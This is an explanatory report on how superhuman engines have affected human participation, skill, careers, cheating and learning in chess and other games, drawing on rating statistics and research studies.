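# Human motivation and learning in games after engines became superhuman

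## When machines passed the best players, and how human play has been measured since

Chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess), draughts, backgammon and poker all now have superhuman programs, meaning programs that are reliably stronger than the best human player under normal match conditions. Draughts programs reached this level in the 1990s, but Go and shogi programs reached it only around 2017. People still hold human-only championships in these games and train with the programs at home, and researchers have used records of their games to study how the programs have affected human play.

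The question matters outside games because people need skill to oversee AI systems, which means checking, correcting or stopping what they do. Checking a diagnosis or a piece of engineering takes some of the skill needed to produce it. If people stop acquiring a skill because machines do it better, then once today's experts retire, there may be no one left who can check the machines or notice that human skill has declined. Games cannot settle whether this will happen, but their players have lived with stronger machines for up to thirty years, and almost every move they made in serious competition is on record.

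### What an engine does

An engine is a program that plays a board game and scores positions. People use it for analysis and training. It has two parts, a search and a way of scoring.

The search tries each legal move from the current position, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, forming a branching tree. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d turns ahead, the tree holds roughly b^d positions. With 30 moves per position and six turns, that is 729 million. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta search, which Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, call the mainstay of game-playing programs. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a piece. The second move must be worse, so the program skips the other replies to it. In the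 best case only b^(d/2) positions remain, or 27,000 in this example.

A search usually stops long before the game ends, so the program has to estimate how good the positions are where it stops. Programmers of older chess engines wrote the rules for this by hand, such as adding points for a queen and deducting some for an exposed king. Gerald Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* describes a program that learned to make these estimates by playing backgammon against itself. TD-Gammon was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which in this case started out random. After each turn, a learning rule adjusted the numbers to bring the previous estimate closer to the next one, and at the end of the game, closer to the actual result.

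AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined this kind of learning with search. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, explains in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many to search them all, so in a match AlphaGo followed only the promising lines and chose the move most likely to win. Go engines usually score a position as a win rate, an estimate from 0 to 100% of one side's chance of winning.

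A chess program that scores positions well can search far fewer of them and still play strongly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

Engines are useful to students of the game because they can score any move, including one they would never play. The user enters the move, the engine searches from the new position, and the difference between that move's score and the best move's score measures the size of the mistake. A beginner can do this during a world championship game and know that the champion has made a mistake before the champion does. The engine gives a score and a line of moves but doesn't explain them, so the person has to work out the reason.

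### Stronger than any person, and solved

The dates below are less tidy than the usual list of famous matches, because one victory does not make a program reliably stronger.

| Game | When machines passed the best people | What the date rests on | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (8×8 board; "checkers" in North America) | By 1996 | Chinook was by then much stronger than every human player | Weakly, in 2007: a draw |
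| Backgammon | Between about 1995 and 2002 | TD-Gammon and at least two similar programs | No |
| Chess | Between 1997 and 2006 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997; Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 | No |
| Go | 2016–2017 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | No |
| Shogi | 2017 | Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō, holder of the Meijin title, in both games of a match | No |
| Poker (Texas hold'em) | 2015–2019 | Two players with fixed bets in 2015, two players with free bets in 2017, six players in 2019 | Two-player game with fixed bets, very nearly, in 2015 |

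Chess best shows how hard it is to date when machines passed the best players. Kasparov, then world champion, lost to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026) calls it the first time a machine beat a world champion in standard tournament play. But the margin was one game, Kasparov had no access to the machine's recent games, and IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine. In 2002 and 2003, Kramnik and Kasparov drew three matches against programs that ran on computers anyone could buy. The last known win by a person against a top program under normal conditions was in November 2005. A year later Kramnik, the reigning champion, lost to Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 without winning a game. If "superhuman" strictly means reliably beating the best players, chess engines reached that level around 2005 or 2006, although the shock came with the 1997 match.

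It is harder still to date when programs passed the best backgammon players, because the dice add luck. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a program called BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 to 1 in July 1979, but a lucky run can decide a short match, and nobody considered the program the better player afterwards. In 1994 Tesauro judged TD-Gammon "extremely close" to the best human players. Four years later it lost a 100-game series to the expert Malcolm Davis by eight points, mainly because of a single blunder with the doubling cube (the device for raising the stakes). Later analysis found that its moves had been better than Davis's. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) claimed that, with a little lookahead, the program surpassed even the best human players.

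Solving a game means establishing the result when neither side makes a mistake, which is a different achievement from beating the best players. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result is known but a strategy for reaching it is not. Hex, for example, is a win for the first player, but nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards. A game is weakly solved when a strategy that secures the result from the opening position is also known. It is strongly solved when the result is known for every position that can arise.

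Draughts, with about 5 × 10^20 positions, is weakly solved. Schaeffer's team started from boards with a single piece and added pieces one at a time, computing the result under perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in that database. The work began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because computers were too slow, resumed in 2001 and ended in 2007 with a proof that perfect play leads to a draw. The resulting strategy never loses, but it may fail to punish an opponent's blunder, since proving a draw doesn't require finding how to win.

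In poker, players hide their cards and the best strategy makes some choices at random, so perfect play means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2015, the program Cepheus came so close to this in two-player poker with fixed bets that the best possible opponent would gain, on average, less than a thousandth of a standard bet per hand. Poker players study with programs called solvers, which compute strategies of this general kind.

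Chess, Go and shogi remain unsolved, and their engines make mistakes. Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs, was already far stronger than any person, but Hassabis recounts that it lost to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess from the rules alone. A superhuman engine's evaluation of a human move is therefore an estimate, though a much more reliable one than a human player's. Programs can evaluate moves with certainty only in solved games or in endgames with few enough pieces.

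### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physics professor Arpad Elo. It is a number from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and expect half a point each per game. At d = 400 the weaker player expects 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09. At d = 800 the weaker player expects 1/101, or about 0.01, which is roughly one point over a hundred games, scored with one win or two draws.

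In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford compares the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, with engine ratings above 3600. If the Elo formula held between people and engines, that difference of at least 718 points would give Carlsen at most 1.6 points in a hundred games.

That figure deserves little trust. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a closed group would change none of its predictions. Ratings are comparable only among players connected by actual games, and ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns that engine ratings come from "pure computer-versus-computer games". Engine ratings also differ between lists. In early 2026 one version of Stockfish was rated near 3800 in very fast games and near 3600 in slower ones. Engines are clearly stronger than people, but measuring the gap requires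 games between the two. Because people now have almost no chance in ordinary games, most of these are played at odds. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without one of its knights.

Human ratings are similarly limited for comparisons across time, because they measure players only against their contemporaries. If every chess player improved by the same amount overnight, no rating would change, so flat ratings are not evidence that people have stopped improving.

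### What to look for in the players

Participation, the simplest of the four outcomes to track, is how many people play in clubs, in tournaments or online, and whether they keep playing. Skill is the quality of the moves people find without help. Using an engine can make someone look brilliant without improving their unaided play, which is what matters for the oversight question.

Originality of play needs two measures, novelty and diversity, because they can move in opposite directions. Novelty is how early a game's sequence of moves departs from every earlier recorded game. Diversity is how widely a population of players spreads over different moves or openings. If an engine discovers a strong new opening and everyone adopts it, the first games are novel, but a year later the population's play is more uniform than before.

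The last outcome, motivation, covers why people play and whether those reasons hold up once a machine is better. Stafford argues, optimistically, that chess boomed after Kasparov's defeat because people like playing it, they want to develop their own skill, and audiences want to see the best human win. The boom shows that a game can keep its players after a machine becomes superhuman at it, but not which of these reasons caused the boom, and some are more robust than others.

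People who play for enjoyment lose nothing when a stronger player exists, as most amateurs always knew one did, though the pleasure may fade if the game turns into memorising a machine's answers. Rank among people still matters as long as only humans are competing, but one player secretly using an engine on a phone can ruin a contest. Whether players can still earn money depends on who pays them. Spectators and sponsors pay to watch people, pupils pay teachers, and poker players win money from weaker opponents. All of these people want something from a human in particular. An employer who needs a sound bridge design may not care whether a person produced it, which is a reason for caution in applying findings from games to paid work.

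### Grading old games, and the problem of cause

Engines let researchers compare play across eras, which ratings could not do. A researcher can run the same engine over a game from 1900 and one from 2020 and measure how far each move falls short of the best one. In Go, the Decision Quality Index expresses this shortfall in percentage points of win rate. For chess, Stafford reports that Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) examined 125 years of professional tournament games and counted how often players chose Stockfish's optimal move. The share rose steadily with players' year of birth, and faster among those born after about 1980.

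Stafford attributes the acceleration to a generation that was still learning when superhuman chess programs reached the home. The dates fit only loosely. A player born in 1980 was already 25 by the time desktop programs regularly beat champions, so the early part of the effect, if engines caused it, must have come from programs that were strong but not yet superhuman. The steady rise before that needs another explanation. Agreement with an engine is also an imperfect measure of understanding. It is easier to match the engine in a position with one obvious move than in one with five reasonable moves, and a player who has memorised twenty opening moves from an engine will match it on those moves without having to think.

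Even a perfect measure of skill would not show why skill changed. Home engines became strong as the internet spread, and the internet gave players large collections of games to study and opponents at any hour. The pandemic of 2020 then kept people indoors with their computers. Participation also matters, because when more children take up a game, the best of them will probably be better, whatever they train with. A comparison of play before and after an engine's arrival combines all these effects with the engine's own, so it cannot show how much the engine contributed.

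The spread of dates in the table helps somewhat to separate the effect of engines from that of the internet. If the internet were the main cause, human play should have changed in every game at about the same time. If engines were, each game should have changed on its own schedule, with Go some ten or twenty years after chess. But learning depends on when ordinary players got hold of a strong program, which can differ from the date of the famous match. Deep Blue never went on sale, and neither did TD-Gammon, although it inspired commercial programs from 1994 on. More convincing evidence comes from within a single game, by comparing players who had an engine with players who did not, or by looking at the moves where the engine's choices went against human habit. For Go and shogi, the period for a clean comparison is short, since the pandemic began four years after AlphaGo's match with Lee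 and less than three after Ponanza's with Satō.

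## Chess: players, audiences and careers since 1997

More people play tournament chess now than in 1997, although the usual figures exaggerate the growth. There were 15,139 internationally rated players in 1993 (Friedel, *Historical chess statistics (1)*, 2025). The International Chess Federation (FIDE) list had 352,234 players in December 2019 (Migla, *Rating analytics*) and 502,209 by mid-2025 (Friedel, *Chess Statistics Today*, 2025). At face value, that is a 33-fold increase since 1993.

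Most of the growth in FIDE's rating list comes from a change in the rules. In 1993 players needed a rating of about 2000 Elo, which is very strong club level, to appear on the list. FIDE then lowered the floor in steps, to 1800 in 2001 and eventually to 1000 in 2012 (ChessBase, *A look at the Elo ratings in the year 2021*), before raising it to 1400 in 2024. Each reduction added club players who had been playing all along, so a fairer comparison counts only people rated 2000 or above. Patzer's Review (2019), a chess blog, broke down the November 2019 list by rating, and its bands from 2000 upwards add up to 69,439 players. That is 4.6 times the 1993 figure, compared with 23 times for the raw totals.

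| Date | Players on the list | Lowest possible rating | Rated 2000 or above | Active in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15,139 | about 2000 | 15,139 | unknown |
| January 2001 | 36,979 | 2000 | 36,979 | unknown |
| Late 2019 | 352,234 | 1000 | 69,439 | 172,848 |
| Mid-2025 | 502,209 | 1400 | unknown | about 201,000 |

Even 4.6 may be too high, because FIDE keeps people on the list after they stop playing. In December 2019, slightly under half of those listed had played in a tournament within the past year. The 1993 total may or may not include lapsed players. If it doesn't, it should be compared with the number of active players above 2000 today. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed a FIDE list from August 2025 with 201,015 players, apparently all active, whose ratings averaged 1745 with a standard deviation of 225. If those ratings followed a bell curve, about 13%,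 or 26,000 people, would be above 2000, which is only 1.7 times the 1993 number.

The counts also err in the other direction, because ratings above 2000 have been falling as new players join. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, vladchess attributes this to the rating system, not a decline in skill. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so they take points from established opponents. ChessMonitor reports that this got worse after the pandemic, during which many young people improved without playing rated tournaments. Someone rated 1950 today may therefore be as good as someone rated 2000 in the past. The number of strong tournament players has probably grown two- to fivefold, but these counts don't support a more precise estimate.

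Engines don't explain the timing of the growth well. *8.4 Ratings change over time* gives 36,979 players for January 2001, all rated above 2000. The number had therefore more than doubled in eight years, before home programs could regularly beat champions, and it then took almost nineteen years to nearly double again. Some of the early rise probably came from national federations registering more of their tournaments with FIDE, which would add existing players to the list without more people playing chess.

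The number of active players is the better guide for recent years. jessjep's *Proportion of Women in Chess* reports that it fell sharply in 2020, when tournaments stopped, and recovered in 2021. By August 2025 it was about 16% higher than in December 2019. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* gives a headline figure of 297,286 for June 2026, but its breakdown by age adds up to 239,259, which is more consistent with the earlier counts. In that breakdown, 41% of active players are under 20, so they were born around the time Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz, or later. Many young people have therefore taken up chess even though no person could beat the best programs, but the figures don't measure how many others this put off.

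### Why the numbers grew

Online play has grown far more. Chess.com, one of the main sites, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million members in November 2026, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Accounts are a poor measure of how many people play, since one person can open several and many users stop playing. Chess.com's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million daily users for January to March 2026, about 4% of the membership at the time but 17.7% more than a year earlier. Most of these people seem to want a human opponent. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23 million games on the site on 17 February 2026, excluding games against bots.

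Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy that came out in October 2020 and ranked first in 63 countries. The blogger vladchess adds live streaming on Twitch and YouTube. These causes overlapped in 2020, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The pandemic cannot explain all of the growth, because daily use was still rising by almost a fifth a year in 2026. People may have taken up the habit during the pandemic and kept it because phones made it easy. Later growth also had local causes. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) credits a surge in India to Gukesh Dommaraju, who became the youngest world champion in history in 2024.

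Engines had been stronger than the champions for about fourteen years by 2020, so their arrival can't explain the jump in online chess that year. They did make online chess more useful to the people who came. A beginner can play a bot of suitable strength at any hour, and an engine can mark the mistakes in every game as soon as it ends. In January 2023, a Chess.com bot called Mittens, a very strong engine presented as a kitten, became a fad. But very little of this requires superhuman strength. A program from the early 1990s could have beaten most of the newcomers and found their worst blunders.

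Differences between countries also suggest that engines, which are free nearly everywhere, do not explain the changes in player numbers. Between December 2019 (Migla's figures) and August 2025 (Thimons's), the number of active players rose by 41% in India and 16% in France but fell by 35% in Russia. Thimons traces India's rise to the world titles of Viswanathan Anand, the country's first grandmaster, and to the investment in coaching that followed.

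The online boom has also been slow to reach tournament chess. Anand, now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that many of the new fans have never been to a chess club and that hardly any buy books. They play a couple of games a day on their phones. Casual players matter for whether chess survives as a pastime, but the 16% rise in active tournament players is a better indication than the 277 million accounts of whether people still work for years to become experts.

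### Watching people with an engine running

Engines have made elite chess easier to watch. Broadcasters run an engine on the live position and show its score next to the board as a bar, part white and part black, which moves as the advantage shifts and jumps when a player blunders. The score is usually in pawns, so +1 means White has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. Jennifer Shahade, who has played and written about both chess and poker, compares following a game this way to watching poker with the players' hidden cards revealed (*Cognitive Ecstasy*, 2026). The suspense comes from not knowing whether the players will find the engine's moves.

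The evaluation bar doesn't show how hard a move is to find. A position can be winning for White only if White finds eight precise moves in a row, and someone watching the bar may conclude that a player missed a win that no human would have seen. Timur Turlov, who became FIDE's president in September 2026, told Averre that casual fans still can't follow broadcasts. He wants AI to display the threats and possibilities on the board, and cameras to track where the players look.

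Chess audiences seem to prefer watching people, even though engines play better moves. Chess.com has run an engine championship for years, but the events highlighted in its report for early 2026 all had human players. The most viewed was the Tata Steel tournament in the Netherlands, whose event page drew more than 1.2 million visits, and the year's broadcasts had reached 3.9 million hours of viewing. The report has no figure for the engine championship, so the comparison is indirect, but the company evidently expects human games to attract its audience. Playing and following chess can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the same quarter, when the number of games on the site rose by 14.5% on the year before and readership of its chess news fell by 62%.

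### Who makes a living

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov stayed at the top of the rating list until he retired in 2005, and no tournament offered the machine his place. He kept his job, although in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026) he jokes about having been "the first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine".

A few players win large prizes. Carlsen won $250,000 for first place at the 2025 Esports World Cup, a video-gaming festival that included chess for the first time. But many more professionals now compete for prize money. Friedel counted 547 grandmasters in 1993, and Thimons found 1,306 on the list of August 2025. (Grandmaster is the highest title. It requires a rating of 2500 and three strong tournament results, and players keep it for life.) Most grandmasters can't live on prizes. Sherwood News reports that the best players often charge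 more than $100 an hour for lessons, and that even the stars earn little compared with Chess.com, which took in over $100 million a year when it had 150 million members. Streaming incomes are mostly private, so it is hard to say how many careers the new audience supports.

Software competes with chess professionals most directly in teaching. Chess.com's course business, where players sell lessons on openings and endgames, had 630,000 active users in early 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. By then, a million people were also using the site's new automated coaches, some of which are named after real players, including Anand. These coaches may replace beginners' paid lessons, or they may produce more players who later want a human teacher, and it isn't possible to tell which from the company's figures.

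### Cheating

Superhuman engines now run on such cheap hardware that organizers of human-only contests will always have to spend money to keep them out. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) adapted Stockfish to run on a 200 MHz home computer of a type first sold in 1995 and estimated the engine's strength at about 3300 Elo.

Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for cheating in June 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). That is about three closures for every hundred new accounts, if accounts were still being opened at the same rate as at the start of the year. The site closed 163,856 accounts for cheating in May, according to *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026), up from roughly 105,000 in October 2025. The rise doesn't prove that cheating has become more common,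 because the number of closures also depends on how many cheats the site catches. *Fair Play Update* (2025) describes new rules for banning accounts automatically, which had caught one group of cheats much faster than before.

Cheating detection is usually statistical. If someone rated 1500 keeps playing the engine's top move in difficult positions, and spends the same few seconds on hard moves as on easy ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works best against people who copy every move. A grandmaster gains a lot from a single hint per game, perhaps only that a winning move exists, and one hint leaves almost no trace in the record. Chess.com therefore reviews titled players' cases individually and requires monitoring software called Proctor in some prize events.

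Cheating also harms honest players. In June 2026 Chess.com returned 46 million rating points to people who had lost them unfairly. Suspicion does harm even without proof. Players who once put a loss to a surprising move down to bad luck, or learned from it, may now also wonder whether the move came from an engine. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to the American Hans Niemann, and later accused him of having cheated more than he admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating online when younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and no investigation established that he cheated in that game. In June 2026 he was ranked twelfth in the world.

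### Openings, draws and second-best moves

For top players, engines have changed preparation more than the game itself. A grandmaster preparing for an opponent takes an opening the opponent likes, runs an engine on each critical position, and builds a tree of moves and replies to memorise. The opponent prepares the same way, with a similar engine. If both choose the engine's best moves, they may play twenty moves from memory and reach an equal position before either has to think.

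The records of world championship matches give only weak support for the idea that strong engines lead to more draws. The figures here exclude the faster tie-break games. Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov drew 104 of their 144 title games between 1984 and 1990, or 72%, when no engine could challenge either of them. Without their first match, which was abandoned after 40 draws in 48 games, they drew 67%. In the seven title matches from 2008 to 2018, the players drew 60 of 80 games, or 75%. All twelve games of the 2018 match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were drawn, which caused much alarm at the time. In the next three matches, in 2021, 2023 and 2024, the rate fell to 24 of 39 games, or 62%, although engines had become even stronger.

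These samples are small, and the players in them are cautious, with a title at stake. Even a clear increase in draws would be hard to interpret, because strong players draw more often when both make fewer mistakes, whether they learned from engines or from books.

One reason the draws did not take over is that players began to avoid the engine's first choice deliberately. Suppose the best move leads to a position both sides have memorised, with an expected score of 0.5. A slightly worse move might score 0.45 against an opponent who has studied it and 0.6 against one who hasn't. If p is the chance that the opponent hasn't, the worse move is the better choice when

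0.45(1 − p) + 0.6p > 0.5,

which means when p is above one third. The numbers are invented, but they show why a move the engine ranks second or fourth can be the practical choice. The engine also makes this sort of gamble safer, since a player can check at home that a dubious opening has no immediate refutation. The advantage wears off quickly. Once a surprise has appeared in a published game, every future opponent can analyse it the same evening.

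Engine preparation need not lead to a quiet, memorised draw, as the sixth game of the 2026 title match between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan showed. Sindarov tried to surprise the champion with the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, an opening that Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) calls risky. On move 13 he gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, and the position became extremely sharp. Gukesh came under pressure on the board and on the clock, blundered on move 23, and lost two moves later. One game can't show that surprise works on average.

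### Carlsen and shuffled chess

Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, announced in July 2022 that he would not defend the title again. He said that he wasn't motivated to play another match, felt he had little to gain, and didn't particularly like playing them. The months of preparation with engines that a title match requires may have contributed, but he had also won five such matches by then, and boredom with winning is enough to explain his decision. He kept playing chess, and in June 2026 ChessStats still ranked him first in the world, 49 points ahead of the next player.

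Carlsen put much of his effort into Freestyle chess, a series he founded with the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner. It uses a form of the game that the former champion Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, in which the pieces behind the pawns are arranged at random shortly before play. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible starting positions, including the ordinary one. Studying each one for an hour would take almost six months of full-time work, so players can't memorise openings in any useful depth and have to think from the first move.

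When Freestyle Chess tried to award its own world title, FIDE objected. After a public dispute, the two agreed to work together, which gave the format official standing (World Chess, 2026). They held a joint championship in Weissenhaus, Germany, in February 2026, with $300,000 in prize money. FIDE had already recognised championships in shuffled chess in 2019 and 2022, but not under the Freestyle name. Shuffling the pieces keeps players from relying on memorised openings, but it doesn't prevent cheating, because an engine plays all 960 starting positions well. FIDE therefore required players to use Proctor in the first stage of the online qualifier.

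A second championship will follow in February 2027, with separate open and women's events. Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualified through 19 weeks of online play (ChessBase, *Pranav Venkatesh and Anna Muzychuk qualify*, 2026). By August, each event had five qualified players and three places left (ChessBase, *Road to Weissenhaus 2027*, 2026). Each final has only eight players, and the format has so far spread mainly among professionals, who have the most memorised openings to escape. Casual players usually leave known theory within a few moves anyway.

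Faster chess also makes preparation matter less, but a new format doesn't guarantee that players will care. At the pilot event of the Total Chess World Championship Tour in Budapest in November 2026, Carlsen forfeited several games, including three in a match against Vladislav Artemiev that was still undecided. According to Lichess' *Total Chess 2026* (2026), the controversy overshadowed Alireza Firouzja's victory. ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the conclusion of the Total Chess World Championship Tour* (2026) reports that FIDE referred the matter to its ethics commission.

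## Chess: what people learn from engines

Tournament players choose better moves than players did a century ago, and juniors improved especially fast when home computers became strong at chess. It is harder to establish how much of this they learned from engines. The best evidence suggests that engines help people who play against them or use them to check their own ideas, but can hold back people who ask them which move to play.

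### Move quality since 1890

The 125-year comparison that Stafford cites is Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners' *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (2020). It compares about 1.6 million moves, from more than 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014, with the choices of one engine, Stockfish 8. According to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020), it leaves out the opening and endgame moves that professionals play from memory. This excludes most memorised moves, but not those that a player has prepared at home beyond published theory.

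Move quality rises steeply until players reach their early twenties, peaks at around 35 and later declines. LMU's *Better than our predecessors* reports that players born later do better at the same age. The improvement followed year of birth more than calendar year, which is what one would expect if people get most out of a new training tool while they are still learning the game. If engines had simply made everyone better prepared from 1998 on, 50-year-olds would have improved along with 20-year-olds.

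A player's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth, so researchers can't change one of the three while holding the other two fixed. To attribute the improvement to birth year, they must also assume something else, such as that ageing affects every generation in the same way. That assumption is reasonable, but researchers can't confirm it from the games alone.

The dataset also includes few people who grew up with superhuman engines. It ends in 2014, when someone born in 1998 was 16, and it covers only world champions and their opponents, so a teenager had to be exceptional to appear in it.

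### Juniors gained most around 1999

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, extended the record to 2021 and included players other than the champions. For each year from 1985, they took the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents, ignoring the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

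The top 20 hardly improved until the mid-1990s, then improved gradually until the early 2010s, when their play levelled off. Bilalić and colleagues looked for sudden changes by fitting models that allow the trend to jump at a date estimated from the data. They found no clear jump in the accuracy of the top 20, but they found one for the juniors in about 1999, with nearly all the estimates of its date between 1998 and 2000. The juniors continued to improve steadily afterwards.

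The size of the gain depends heavily on which players a study counts. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves matching the engine's first choice rose by about 2% among the top 20, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of over 8% in the same period. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that Strittmatter's narrower sample of champions and their opponents explains the difference. The smaller figure probably better reflects how much elite play improved, since it covers players of the same rank throughout.

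Accuracy among the top 20 players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine on sale (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is not strong evidence that engines made players more accurate, because engine strength rose through most of the period, and anything else that rose with it, such as internet access or the size of game databases, would correlate with accuracy too.

The juniors' jump is more informative because they were about 200 Elo points weaker than the top 20, so a program that still couldn't beat the champions was already strong enough for them to learn from. The age record for becoming a grandmaster also fell. Bobby Fischer set it in 1958 at 15 and a half, and it stood until 1991, but by 2002 it was 12 years and 7 months. However, these children got access to the internet at the same time as the engines, and Bilalić and colleagues call their own evidence for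 the engines' role largely circumstantial.

Elite chess players' accuracy did not visibly improve after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s, though Go professionals improved markedly after theirs appeared. Magnus Carlsen played 125 elite games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. During that run he gave up pieces for long-term advantages more readily than before, and in June 2019 he called AlphaZero his "hero". His accuracy in those years was high but below its 2012–2013 peak. He may have become harder to play against without his moves getting any closer to Stockfish's choices, and accuracy scores would not measure that improvement. A simpler explanation for the lack of visible improvement is that engines were already so much stronger than people that further gains added little to their value for teaching.

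Accuracy among the top players and juniors dropped in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic as possible reasons. Their change-point analysis did not identify the drop as a lasting shift, so it does not show that deskilling has begun.

### A practice opponent that is always at home

The effect of engines is easier to separate from that of the internet by looking at a time before the internet. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied chess computers, which went on sale in 1977. These were weak by later standards and of little use to elite players, but they were readily available. People improve at chess by playing good opponents, who are scarce, particularly for someone in a small town whose club meets once a week.

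The study draws on more than 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games. Gaessler and Piezunka looked for events outside the players' control that determined who could get a chess computer. West Germans could buy one from 1977, while Soviet players had no comparable access. In 1989 the Iron Curtain opened, and players in the East gained access to computers that Westerners had used for years. Because the Soviet players started out stronger, the study compares how much each group improved in both cases.

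Players with access to computers improved more, by roughly 11 Elo points a year according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Under the Elo formula, a player who gains 11 Elo points on a previously equal opponent can expect to score 51.6 out of 100 games instead of 50. If the advantage built up for five years, the expected score would be about 58. Bilalić and colleagues note that the players who benefited were weaker than the machines, which agrees with the later pattern among juniors.

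West Germany and the Soviet Union differed in far more than chess computers, and 1989 brought Eastern players foreign tournaments and economic upheaval as well as new equipment. The result is still fairly convincing because the advantage appeared at two different dates and in different groups. A special circumstance in West Germany around 1977 could not easily explain what happened in the East after 1989.

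Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess computers were an imperfect substitute for human training partners because they did not make characteristically human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. People tend to overlook a knight's retreat, for instance, or to keep attacking after the attack has failed, and a good tournament player learns to expect this. In *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* (INSEAD Knowledge), Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining machine training with practice against people.

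A chess computer of this sort plays as the person's opponent. The person still has to find all their own moves, as they must in tournaments, where the rules forbid computers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* gives this as the reason the precedent was good. A modern engine can just as easily help the player choose moves.

### Who asks for feedback, and after which games

On Lichess, a free, non-profit chess site, anyone can have Stockfish analyze a finished game. The analysis shows how much each mistake worsened the player's position and which move was better. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, used the site to study how people use feedback from a superhuman engine when nobody makes them study.

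Lichess shows whether someone requested an analysis of a game but not who requested it. Riedl and Bogert therefore looked only at games between people and bots, where the person almost certainly made the request. They followed 52,251 people through up to 50 rated games each, for a total of 403,010 games, and graded the play with Stockfish 16.

Only 29% of players analysed any of their games. Among those who analysed some games but not others, the chance of analysing a game was 21% after a win and 11% after a loss. Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses, with the odds rising by about 23% for roughly every 300 extra rating points.

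In the simplest version of their analysis, Riedl and Bogert compared each person's play with the same person's play at other times. Each previously analysed loss was associated with a gain of 0.05 points of accuracy, on a scale of 100, and each analysed win with a drop of 0.05, so looking only at losses would seem the better habit. These amounts are tiny, since 20 analysed losses would correspond to a gain of one point, while accuracy typically varies by about 6.5 points from game to game.

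Even that small gain may not come from the engine. When players are especially motivated, they might analyse more losses but also solve more puzzles and concentrate harder. Riedl and Bogert tried to remove this influence using two factors that affect how much people use the analysis but shouldn't otherwise affect how well they play: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people analysed on the same day, a number that falls when Lichess has server trouble. They predicted each player's use from these factors and added the unpredicted part to the main calculation as a stand-in for motivation. The effects of analysing losses and wins then both went to zero.

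They interpret this to mean that motivated people would have learned just as much without the engine, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Players choose when to first click the analysis button, quite possibly when they are especially keen, and the number of games other people analyse on a given day is a poor measure of one player's access to analysis. The period is also short, since players who reached 50 bot games took 53 days on average and chess skill takes years to build. The correction gives good reason to distrust the raw gain of 0.05, but weaker reason to think that studying one's losses is useless. An earlier version of the work, Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, still reported that feedback on failures improves later play.

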